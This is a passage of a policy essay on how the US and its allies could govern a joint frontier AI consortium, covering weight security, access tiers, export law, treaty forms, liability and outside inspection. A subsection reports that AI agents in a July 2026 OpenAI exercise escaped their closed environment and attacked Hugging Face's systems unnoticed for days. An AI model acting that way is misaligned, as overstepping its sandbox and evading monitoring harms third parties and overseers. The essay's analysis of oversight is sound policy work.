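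This is useful against hackers and dishonest employees but much weaker against a government that controls the building. TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what they are running. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against people who can take a machine apart. The leading chip designers are also American, so Washington could try to order one of them to approve altered software.

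The founders should assume that a determined host country would eventually get the weights. They could limit the damage by keeping sealed copies in two or more countries. If the United States seized the weights in Texas, the allies would still have a working model in Canada or Germany, and Washington would gain less from breaking the agreement.

They could also split a finished model between two countries, running the first half of the calculation in one and the second half in the other, so that neither host had all the weights. Data would make a round trip between the sites for each word or part of a word the model produced. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds across the Atlantic, the model could produce at most about 12 a second. With 20 milliseconds between two European sites, the limit would be 50, which is fast enough for most conversations. Training could not be split this way because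 it needs much more traffic between chips.

The founders must also decide whether a sealed copy's keys expire. If the keys need renewing every week, whoever renews them can cut off the user by refusing. If they never expire, nobody can stop a member that misuses the model. Renewal should require fewer founders than the first unlocking. For example, six founders might have to agree to unlock a new model, but any four could keep an approved one running. Washington alone could not cut off Germany, but six founders together could still shut down a dangerous copy by refusing to renew its keys.

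### Access tiers and limits on purpose

A consortium that gave its founders fuller access than later members and outsiders, as Forethought suggests, could offer four levels:

| Level | What the member can do | If the supplier cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through an interface | Use the finished model with its safeguards | Loses the model at once |
| Training inside the consortium's data centre | Adapt the model to its language or hospitals without receiving the weights | Loses the adapted version too |
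| Sealed copy at home | Run the model on its own machines | Keeps the model until the keys expire |
| Full copy | Remove the safeguards, build new models | Keeps the model for good |

The second level is risky because even a small amount of further training can weaken a model's safeguards. The consortium would therefore have to test each adapted version before the member used it.

Founders can also limit what members use the model for. A field-of-use licence allows a technology to be used only for listed activities, as Intelsat's free licence did. An AI licence might cover health care, schools and public administration but exclude weapons. At the first two levels, the consortium could check requests against the list, although this would mean reading, for example, doctors' questions about their patients. It could build some of the checks into a sealed copy, but it would have to trust a member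 with a full copy. Forethought hopes that AI might monitor models for military use, but calls this far from certain.

The Urenco plant in New Mexico shows how unclear a limit on a technology's purpose can become. Garvey (2012), *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, is a Congressional Research Service memorandum responding to a congressman's question about legal restrictions on the uranium produced there, written when the agreement that allowed the plant was twenty years old. A limit on how centrifuges may be used does not obviously apply to everything the enriched uranium later helps to make.

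AI licences would have the same problem with a model's answers. If a model licensed for schools writes a piece of software, and an army later uses that software, the licence should specify whether that is a breach. A ban covering every later use of an answer would be impossible to enforce. A narrower rule would be practical, such as a ban on using answers to train another frontier model or on requesting them to design a weapon.

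### Export licences and the AUKUS exemption

A member's licence for weights held in the United States would also need American permission. The State Department controls exports of weapons and military data, while the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter.

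An existing export rule could help a consortium that splits its keys. Since 2016, the Commerce Department has not normally treated sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if strong encryption protects it for the whole journey and the sender keeps the key from third parties. The consortium could arguably store encrypted weights in Canada or Germany without a licence, though it would need one when the founders released the key parts, unless another exemption applied. The allies would then have the file at home before any dispute began, and Washington would have to block the release of the keys instead of a shipment. But a letter like the one in June could remove this advantage, so the treaty should protect the arrangement explicitly.

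AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has a broader exemption. Since 1 September 2024 the State Department has let approved governments, companies and other bodies in the three countries exchange most military goods and data without individual licences. The normal rules still apply to a list of excluded technologies. The United States granted the exemption after deciding that Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to its own.

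The AUKUS exemption in its present form would do little for a joint AI model. It applies to the State Department's export rules, and a general-purpose model normally falls under the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department had relaxed its controls for Australia and Britain in April 2024, but the June letter covered all countries, and British users lost access with everyone else. Only two of the eight allied founders in Forethought's plan belong to AUKUS. A British company would also need American permission to pass material it had received under the exemption to a Dutch partner.

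The allies could ask both departments for a similar exemption covering weights, training software, key parts and remote use for every member. In return, they would probably have to accept comparable export controls, which would restrict what their own universities and companies could share with outsiders. This would be harder for Germany and the Netherlands than it was for Britain, because the EU sets most of their export rules for technology with both civilian and military uses.

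## How the United States could legally join

An export exemption for the allies would be worth little if the next president could cancel it. Whether that could happen depends on the legal form in which the United States joined. Most countries call any binding agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for an agreement that two thirds of the Senate has approved (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*), and call every other binding agreement an executive agreement. Some executive agreements have the approval of both houses of Congress, and others rest on the president's authority alone. Presidents and their departments also sign nonbinding declarations.

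| Route | Who can make it | Who can end it | Can it override export statutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators voting | In practice, the president alone | Yes, if courts can apply it directly, until Congress passes a later law |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in both houses | In practice, the president alone, who cannot repeal the approving law | Yes, through the approving law |
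| President's own agreement | The president | Any later president | No |
| Political declaration | The president or a department | Any signatory, at any time | No |

### Votes in Congress and export law

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor of a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which was five votes short of approval, though 61 votes are enough to pass almost any ordinary bill. The Senate can also attach conditions to its approval, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

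Even an approved treaty may leave export law unchanged. American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is self-executing, meaning it takes effect without a further law. A self-executing treaty ranks equally with a federal statute, and if they conflict, the more recent one prevails. In 2007 the Bush administration signed treaties with Britain and Australia that would let approved companies exchange military goods without export licences. The Senate approved them in 2010 on the condition that they were not self-executing, so Congress also had to change the export statute. The British treaty came into force in 2012 and the Australian one in 2013. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect several generations of models after it was signed.

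An agreement approved by Congress needs a simple majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes. Congress can approve it before or after the negotiations, and can amend export law in the same bill. The United States joined the IMF and the World Bank this way in 1945. Under the approving act, American officials may not agree to change the American quota or amend the IMF's articles unless Congress authorises it. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give China and other growing economies more votes, but Congress did not consent until December 2015. Allies who accepted a small share in an AI consortium in return for a larger one later could face a similar wait.

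A president can conclude an agreement alone within weeks, but the agreement cannot override a statute. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada on seed potatoes because the president had bypassed the procedure Congress had set for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court later decided the case on another ground.

This limit is less serious for AI exports than it sounds, because export statutes leave most decisions to the president's officials. The Commerce Department used this discretion when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. A president could promise the allies not to use it against them, and the promise would not contradict any statute. But the next president would have the same discretion and could ignore the promise. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again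 in January 2026.

MacAskill's plan would need Congress in any case. The government can spend only what Congress appropriates, and the American share of a $1 trillion training run would be $520 billion. The plan's ban on frontier training outside the project would also have to bind American companies, and a president almost certainly could not impose that ban through an agreement made without Congress.

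### Comsat's charter

In 1961 the Kennedy administration was divided over whether a private company, the future Comsat, should hold the American share of the satellite system, according to Forethought. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought passing a law would take too long. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments itself, and the Justice Department feared a private monopoly. The compromise, a private company under government influence, still required a law. Some senators objected so strongly to giving the technology to private owners that the Senate had to vote to end the debate, for the first time in 35 years. Kennedy signed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* (U.S. Congress) on 31 August.

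The Act made Comsat a for-profit company, not a government agency. Comsat had 15 directors, all American citizens. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half the shares. Foreigners could own up to a fifth of the rest, or 10% of the company if the telephone and telegraph companies held their full half. The United States joined Intelsat in 1964 through executive agreements, which did not go to the Senate for a treaty vote.

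A chartered company has freedoms that an agency lacks. An agency generally depends on yearly appropriations, pays its staff on government scales and follows federal purchasing rules. As a chartered company, Comsat could commit money years ahead and match private salaries. Its first share sale raised $200 million and was oversubscribed. It had also ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the partners signed. An AI company with the same freedoms could compete for researchers and reserve chips long before Congress passed a budget.

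This freedom created a conflict of interest. Comsat's directors had to earn a profit for the shareholders, but the U.S. president had to ensure that the company's dealings with foreign governments served American foreign policy. AT&T, which bought more than a quarter of the shares, was also a Comsat customer and owned undersea cables that competed with satellites. Congress limited AT&T's influence by letting each telephone company vote for no more than three directors. The nine other directors could also outvote the telephone companies' six if they agreed with each other.

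If Congress chartered a similar company for AI, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic bought half of it, they would help decide how the United States voted on training runs for models that competed with their own. The allies would negotiate with diplomats, but the company's board would cast the American vote, and the president would have appointed only a fifth of its directors. Congress could prevent the conflict of interest by barring AI developers from the board, as MacAskill's plan bars companies from voting, but that would also exclude the people who best understand the technology.

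Two other clauses of the Act would worry allies if Congress copied them into an AI charter. One let Congress amend or repeal the Act at any time. In 1969 Congress changed how shareholders elected the directors, though it kept the three presidential appointees, and the rules on the board lapsed in March 2000, according to the U.S. Code. The other clause left the United States free to create further satellite systems for special government needs or in the national interest. A similar clause for AI would let Washington build a separate and perhaps better model for its own use.

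### The space station and ITER

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed the present agreement on the International Space Station in January 1998. For most of the partners it is a treaty that their parliaments ratified, but for the United States it is an executive agreement. Each partner keeps legal control of the modules it supplies, and all spending depends on funding from national legislatures. Under NASA's memorandum with ESA, the partners on the main coordinating board seek consensus, but the NASA chair may decide if they fail to reach it in time. Any partner may leave with a year's notice.

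The agreement did not protect the station from Congress. In June 1993, almost five years after the allies had signed an earlier version, the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project. In 2000 Congress restricted American payments to Russia for the station because of Russian help with Iranian weapons programmes. When NASA later needed to buy seats on Russian spacecraft, the executive agreement did not exempt it from the statute, and it had to wait until Congress changed the law in 2005. An AI agreement of this kind would be just as vulnerable if Congress tightened export law.

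Congress set the terms for American participation in ITER, the fusion reactor in France, before the partners signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 authorised the energy secretary to negotiate and required him to obtain, among other things, full access to the project's data, protection from cost overruns on other members' parts, and a share of the high-technology manufacturing at least proportional to what the United States paid. A similar list for an AI consortium would probably include full access to the model weights and a guaranteed share of the chip orders, and negotiators would have little room to trade either away.

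The 2005 Act authorised participation, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. For 2008 the administration asked for about $160 million, and Congress provided less than $11 million. Under the ITER Agreement, no member could leave during the first ten years, and a member that leaves later still owes its share of the construction costs, but the other members could not make Congress pay on time. ITER survived because parts for a fusion reactor can arrive a year late. An AI laboratory that lost 93% of its American money for a year would probably lose its best researchers.

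### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition closest to an AI consortium, is based on a declaration. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed first, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). By then, 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

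The *Pax Silica Declaration* promises that its signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology, and it lists frontier models among the fields for cooperation. It has no voting rules, budget, exit procedure or means of enforcement. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new policy on semiconductors.

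Pax Silica grew quickly partly because governments could sign it without parliamentary ratification, but they can change the text just as easily. The version printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* praises President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy and refers to "countries or entities of concern". The copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits both passages and describes dependencies as "excessive" rather than "coercive". If both copies are accurate, members of the coalition have endorsed different promises.

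In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment noted that the promise of access did not yet come with any licensing requirement. In June the Commerce Department imposed such a requirement on Anthropic's models. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia had been members for six months by then, but the declaration gave them no exemption and no one to appeal to.

The EU joined Pax Silica during the cut-off. On 25 June, the European Commission announced that it had signed the declaration on the EU's behalf (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Earlier that month, Commission officials had told member states that the text was "not legally binding" and that they would ask Washington to confirm European access to advanced chips without export restrictions (Agence Europe, *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*). Some governments had feared that the United States would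 use the initiative to divide them.

A declaration can still be a useful first step because it brings together the officials who would negotiate a firmer agreement. But it will not reassure allies that want independence. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* attributes their growing interest in digital sovereignty partly to the fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force them into diplomatic agreements.

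### Who can take the United States out

Under international law, a country may leave a treaty if it follows the treaty's exit clause, usually by giving notice. American law is less clear about who may decide to give that notice, because the Constitution doesn't cover how to end a treaty. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress generally shared the decision. A president first acted alone in 1899, and this became normal practice during the twentieth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

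In 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the dispute a question for politicians. Justice Powell thought it was too early for a court to intervene because Congress as a whole had not yet opposed the president. Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped shape the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that the mainstream legal view lets a president withdraw from a treaty alone.

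In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids presidents to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The law has not been tested in court. In a 2020 opinion, Justice Department lawyers claimed that the power to leave treaties belongs to the president alone and that Congress cannot restrict it. They were defending the first Trump administration, which had ignored a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress in withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. The opinion does not bind the courts, but executive branch officials have historically followed such opinions.

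The Congressional Research Service thinks judges might now be more willing to hear such a dispute, partly because of a 2012 Supreme Court ruling. Finding someone entitled to sue would be harder, because a plaintiff must have suffered a particular injury, and members of Congress have often failed to show one.

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered departments to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The legal form of American membership did little to protect it. The list includes the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992; the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, for which Congress authorised money when it approved the North American trade agreement in 1993; and the Freedom Online Coalition, whose governments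 work together on the basis of a declaration.

ITER may be missing from the list because the United States pays for much of its share in parts built by American firms and laboratories, which gives members of Congress a reason to defend it. Domestic supporters probably protect an international project better than its legal form does. An AI consortium with a data centre in Texas would have such supporters, though they would care more about the data centre than about the allies' access to the model.

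A president might not be able to reverse a predecessor's withdrawal from an AI treaty. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe both leaving and rejoining as a legal grey zone. If rejoining required another two-thirds vote in the Senate, a single withdrawal could be permanent.

### Rights written into a statute

Allies could reasonably use an agreement the president makes alone for something they could do without, such as a year of joint safety testing. They should not close a national laboratory in return for such an agreement. A treaty would need more votes than an agreement approved by Congress, but a president could probably withdraw from either just as easily, so the extra votes would gain the allies little.

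Approval by Congress could also help the consortium's legal protections outlast American membership, because a president who leaves an agreement cannot repeal the law that Congress passed to carry it out. If that law exempted the consortium's members from export licences, the exemption could survive an American exit. Laws that carry out trade agreements normally contain a clause that ends them when the agreement ends, so the drafters would have to leave that clause out. They would also have to limit the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use to block dealings with foreigners.

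Congress would probably insist on a national-security exception. The allies could ask that any order under the exception name a particular country and expire after 30 days unless Congress extended it. With those limits, the Commerce Department could still stop exports to an ally that had leaked model weights, but an order against all foreigners, like the one in June, would be unlawful.

The allies would also want the United States to contribute early. Congress can provide money several years ahead, as it did for chip factories in 2022, but a later Congress can take back any money the government has not yet committed. Chips already installed in Canada or Germany would be much harder to take back.

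Finally, someone must be able to enforce the law in court. A chartered company like Comsat could show that it had lost contracts and revenue, while a senator usually cannot show a comparable loss. But a company whose directors included presidential appointees, and whose business depended on government licences, might hesitate to sue the president. Congress could give allied governments and the company's minority shareholders an explicit right to sue.

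## Who answers for safety

A right to sue would let allied governments defend their own access to a model. It would do nothing for a foreign hospital that lost its records to a cyber attack by that model, or for an engineer who thought the next training run too dangerous to start. The founders would have to decide who judges whether the work is safe and stops it if it is not, who inspects those judges from outside, and who pays for the harm if they are wrong. The older institutions gave these three duties to very different people:

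| | Judges the danger | Inspects from outside | Pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Nobody, as it had no real safety role | Nobody | Investors, in proportion to their shares |
| CERN | Its own scientists and managers | French and Swiss authorities, for radiation | CERN, if it accepts the claim or waives its immunity |
| ESA | ESA | The French space agency, at the launch site | ESA first, then its member states |
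| Airbus | Airbus | Aviation regulators in each market | The company, and until 2001 its partners without limit |

Intelsat is the least useful model here, because its satellite failures could hardly hurt anyone. Under its permanent rules of 1973, members could not claim against Intelsat or each other when its telephone links broke down.

### CERN and the black holes

Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN had asked a group of physicists to study such dangers, and in 2003 they found no cause for concern. A second group of five, four of whom worked at CERN, updated the work in 2008.

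Their main argument was that cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. The group estimated that these collisions had already amounted to about a million LHC research programmes. Critics answered that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists replied that cosmic rays also strike white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have survived for a very long time. A committee of outside scientists that advises the CERN Council endorsed the report.

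CERN therefore judged its own project, but any physicist could check the reasoning against published astronomy. An AI laboratory's safety case would rest mostly on tests of a secret model, which outsiders could not repeat. Outside checks matter because a low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. If reviewers put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that they have made a basic mistake, the possible mistake is a much larger worry than the calculated risk. A second, independent team is the best way to find it.

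Opponents of the collider also went to court in the United States and Germany, but the courts did not rule on the physics. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in March 2008 to halt American work on the collider until the US government had completed an environmental review. A federal judge dismissed the case that September, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found the feared harm speculative and held that the United States, with only observer status at CERN, did not control the collider. In February 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to act against the experiments. The court held that she had not explained coherently how they could cause a disaster, and that the size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from doing so.

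Plaintiffs against an AI consortium might get further. If the United States held 52% of the votes and hosted the data centres, its lawyers could not argue that it had no control. Plaintiffs could also quote AI developers. CERN's physicists saw no danger, but Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Even so, a court would probably act too slowly to stop a four-month training run.

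### Regulators who can ground an aircraft

Regulators, not just Airbus's own engineers, must judge an aircraft design safe before Airbus may sell it. The French and German authorities certified the A300 in March 1974, and the American regulator, the FAA, followed in May. An EU agency now handles certification for Europe.

For the A380, Airbus had to show that everyone on board could get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, with half the exits blocked. In Hamburg in March 2006, 853 volunteers and 20 crew did it in 78 seconds. Regulators had fixed the limit long before Airbus designed the aircraft, so the company could not adjust the test to suit the result.

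Nobody has agreed on comparable tests for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food, and that outsiders cannot reliably judge developers' safety claims. Firms that want to audit models are waiting for a globally recognised benchmark, according to *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay that recommends aviation as a model for AI oversight.

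Certification can also fail. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, but the FAA, the regulator in Boeing's own country, waited until 13 March.

Allies should therefore keep their own regulators even if they join a consortium with a good safety office. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes an October 2026 commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and the EU's members admit AI models to their combined markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. A ban on sales would pressure the developer, as the grounding pressured Boeing, but it would come too late to prevent damage a model caused while its makers were still testing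 it.

### Paying for the damage

The 1972 Space Liability Convention has the clearest rules on compensation. A state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. For an organisation like ESA, which has accepted the Convention, the victim's government claims from the organisation first. If the money does not arrive within six months of a settlement or ruling, the government can claim from the members that have ratified the Convention. Each is liable for the whole sum. If ESA failed to pay €900 million, the claimant could demand all of it from one small member, which would then have to recover the other members' shares.

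Governments have formally used the Convention only once, after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million and accepted C$3 million in 1981.

An AI treaty could copy the joint liability, but it would also need a way to trace damage to a model. Everybody can see whose satellite fell, while a victim of a cyber attack may never learn which model carried it out. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI laboratories disclose too little about their tests, safety measures and management for anyone to establish liability after an accident. They want developers to document safety systematically, as is already done in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. A consortium's treaty could require an arbitrator to presume that a laboratory's model did the damage if the laboratory could not produce its logs.

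If the founders write no rule on liability, victims may end up in the position of the Tin Council's creditors. The International Tin Council was an organisation of more than twenty governments that bought tin to keep the price up. It ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal brokers around £900 million, and its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the Council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts. The governments eventually paid £182.5 million to settle, about a fifth of the debt.

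The partners in Airbus Industrie, by contrast, had unlimited liability. A creditor had to ask Airbus Industrie to pay first, but could then demand the whole sum from any partner, even the Spanish firm with a 4.2% share. Unlimited liability gives partners a strong reason to watch each other, but few finance ministries would accept it for AI, and the legal form of the new European lab excludes it by default.

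Nuclear treaties offer a possible compromise. The operator of a reactor pays without proof of fault, but only up to a limit, and must carry insurance or other cover for that amount. If the nine members in MacAskill's plan created a fund of €10 billion, the United States would owe €5.2 billion for its 52%. In the simplified version with eight equal allies, each ally would owe €600 million. A ceiling protects the members' budgets, but victims would go uncompensated for losses above it in the kind of catastrophe that most worries safety researchers.

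### The safety clause in MacAskill's draft

Under the draft treaty Forethought published, the contracted laboratory would follow a "responsible scaling policy" approved by two thirds of the votes. AI companies use this or similar names for documents in which they list dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards as their models come closer to having them.

The draft improves on present practice in one respect, because a contractor could not weaken the policy on its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says developers have backslid on commitments they set themselves.

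The draft also requires extensive testing of the models to minimise the risk of losing control of them. The models must not be able to help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan, such as making a new biological weapon, and even a state must not be able to steal them. But MacAskill does not say who would do the testing, so the contractor would presumably test its own work.

Two voting rules widen the gap. The draft lets training start before the members have agreed on a policy, and starting a run takes only a simple majority, so the United States could begin while the allies were still arguing about safeguards. Enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could also block any action against a contractor that broke the policy. It would have a reason to do so if the contractor were an American company, as seems likely.

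The project may inspect any large model that a member trains on its own, but nobody has the same right to inspect the project, which would be building the more dangerous model. The draft also has no rule on compensation.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for the US committee on foreign investment explains that the law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The same test suits such clauses. The article applies it to the accord on "super intelligence" that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, in which the companies only "believe" that each "should" adopt certain controls. MacAskill's wording, that development "will follow" the policy, is firmer, but it fails the test on verification, and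 on enforcement whenever the largest member objects.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed safety features for an AGI project run by the US government, and a consortium could adopt several of them. A board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse a new training run. Engineers and managers could each trigger an emergency pause. One team would manage the risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Researchers who disagreed with their managers could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

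She would also require tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows by a set factor. In 2025 the factor was two in OpenAI's safety framework, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. A run that raised effective compute tenfold would trigger three rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule and one under each of the others. Allies would do well to fix the factor in the treaty, because a contractor in a hurry would prefer a larger one, which requires fewer tests.

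Hastings-Woodhouse wrote for a single government, which could appoint the whole board. In a consortium, experts from several countries would need fixed terms so that their governments could not recall them over an unwelcome vote.

### The agents that got out during tests

In July 2026, during an exercise at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Common Dreams, this went unnoticed for days until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported other incidents.

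Under MacAskill's rules, a consortium's members would have had nothing to vote on, because they decide when to deploy a model and this was a test. Only the engineers running the exercise could have stopped the agents, and they did not know what was happening. For this kind of accident, the duty to judge and stop has to start with monitoring by a team that does not answer to the people running the test and can end it without asking anyone.

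Engineers who learned of a safety incident would also have to report it. No federal law in the United States obliges AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and the September accord sets no deadline for telling regulators, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. European law is stricter, but it is unclear which incidents it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a cyber incident without physical damage might not count as a "serious incident" under the Act. The European Commission, which alone enforces these rules for models, reads the term as including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its infrastructure. Developers would be wise to follow that reading, though no court has confirmed it yet.

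A consortium should not depend on either law. Its treaty could require the laboratory to alert the victim and every member's regulator within hours. Governments can send warnings that quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that American intelligence agencies built a system for urgent messages in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

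Hugging Face, the victim in July, can sue OpenAI, which is an ordinary company. It could not sue a laboratory with CERN's immunity unless the laboratory agreed, so the treaty would need a standing waiver for damage to outsiders.

### Members as watchdogs, and an inspector from outside

The main objection to a joint project is that it would judge its own safety. Its managers would have promised results to nine treasuries, and its members would have paid too much to welcome bad news. If the members also banned frontier training elsewhere, no rival laboratory would have the experience to notice the project's mistakes.

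MacAskill expects the members to check one another, because each government would fear losing power to the others and so demand checks and balances. This argument is persuasive when the danger is that one member seizes power. Canada, for example, would look hard for signs that Washington was copying the weights, because Canada would lose out.

This argument is less persuasive for accidents, which could harm every member and give none an advantage. If all the members were anxious to stay ahead of China, they might all prefer not to look closely at the risks. CERN's members have long watched each other's budgets and contracts, but they left physicists to judge whether its collider could create dangerous black holes.

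An outside inspector would not have that shared interest. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an analysis for the website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports the technical part of this claim. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others after major investment. The problem it studies is harder than a consortium's because it has to allow for states that cheat. Consortium members could let inspectors in from the first day and design the data centres for inspection.

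An inspector with enough independence, money and power is harder to find. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, and Delo put it at $15 million. Britain's institute gets about eight times as much by Associated Press' figures and almost six times by Delo's.

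According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would not let government evaluators block a release. Such evaluators could warn the public, but a consortium's inspector would also need the authority to withhold approval for the next stage of work, as the French regulator can at ITER.

Washington's export order stopped Anthropic's models in June. But Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. Allies would have good reason to support that, since an agency bound by published rules would have to justify its decisions, and allies could challenge those justifications.

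Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would separate the builder from the inspector. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project, while an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor national regulators. States whose regulators lacked the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips. This sanction would work against most countries but much less well against the United States, whose companies design the chips.

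The allies could instead have their own testing institutes inspect the joint laboratory as one team. The institutes would then need to be checked too, and an allied body could do this the way the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation while leaving them to supervise the airlines. Under the treaty, an institute that failed an audit could be suspended from approving training runs.

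Funding the inspectors would be the easiest part. A thousandth of the $1 trillion that MacAskill projects for the largest training run would give them $1 billion, more than ten times what Britain's institute gets in a year. The members should pay it before the run begins, so that nobody could cut the budget after an unwelcome finding.
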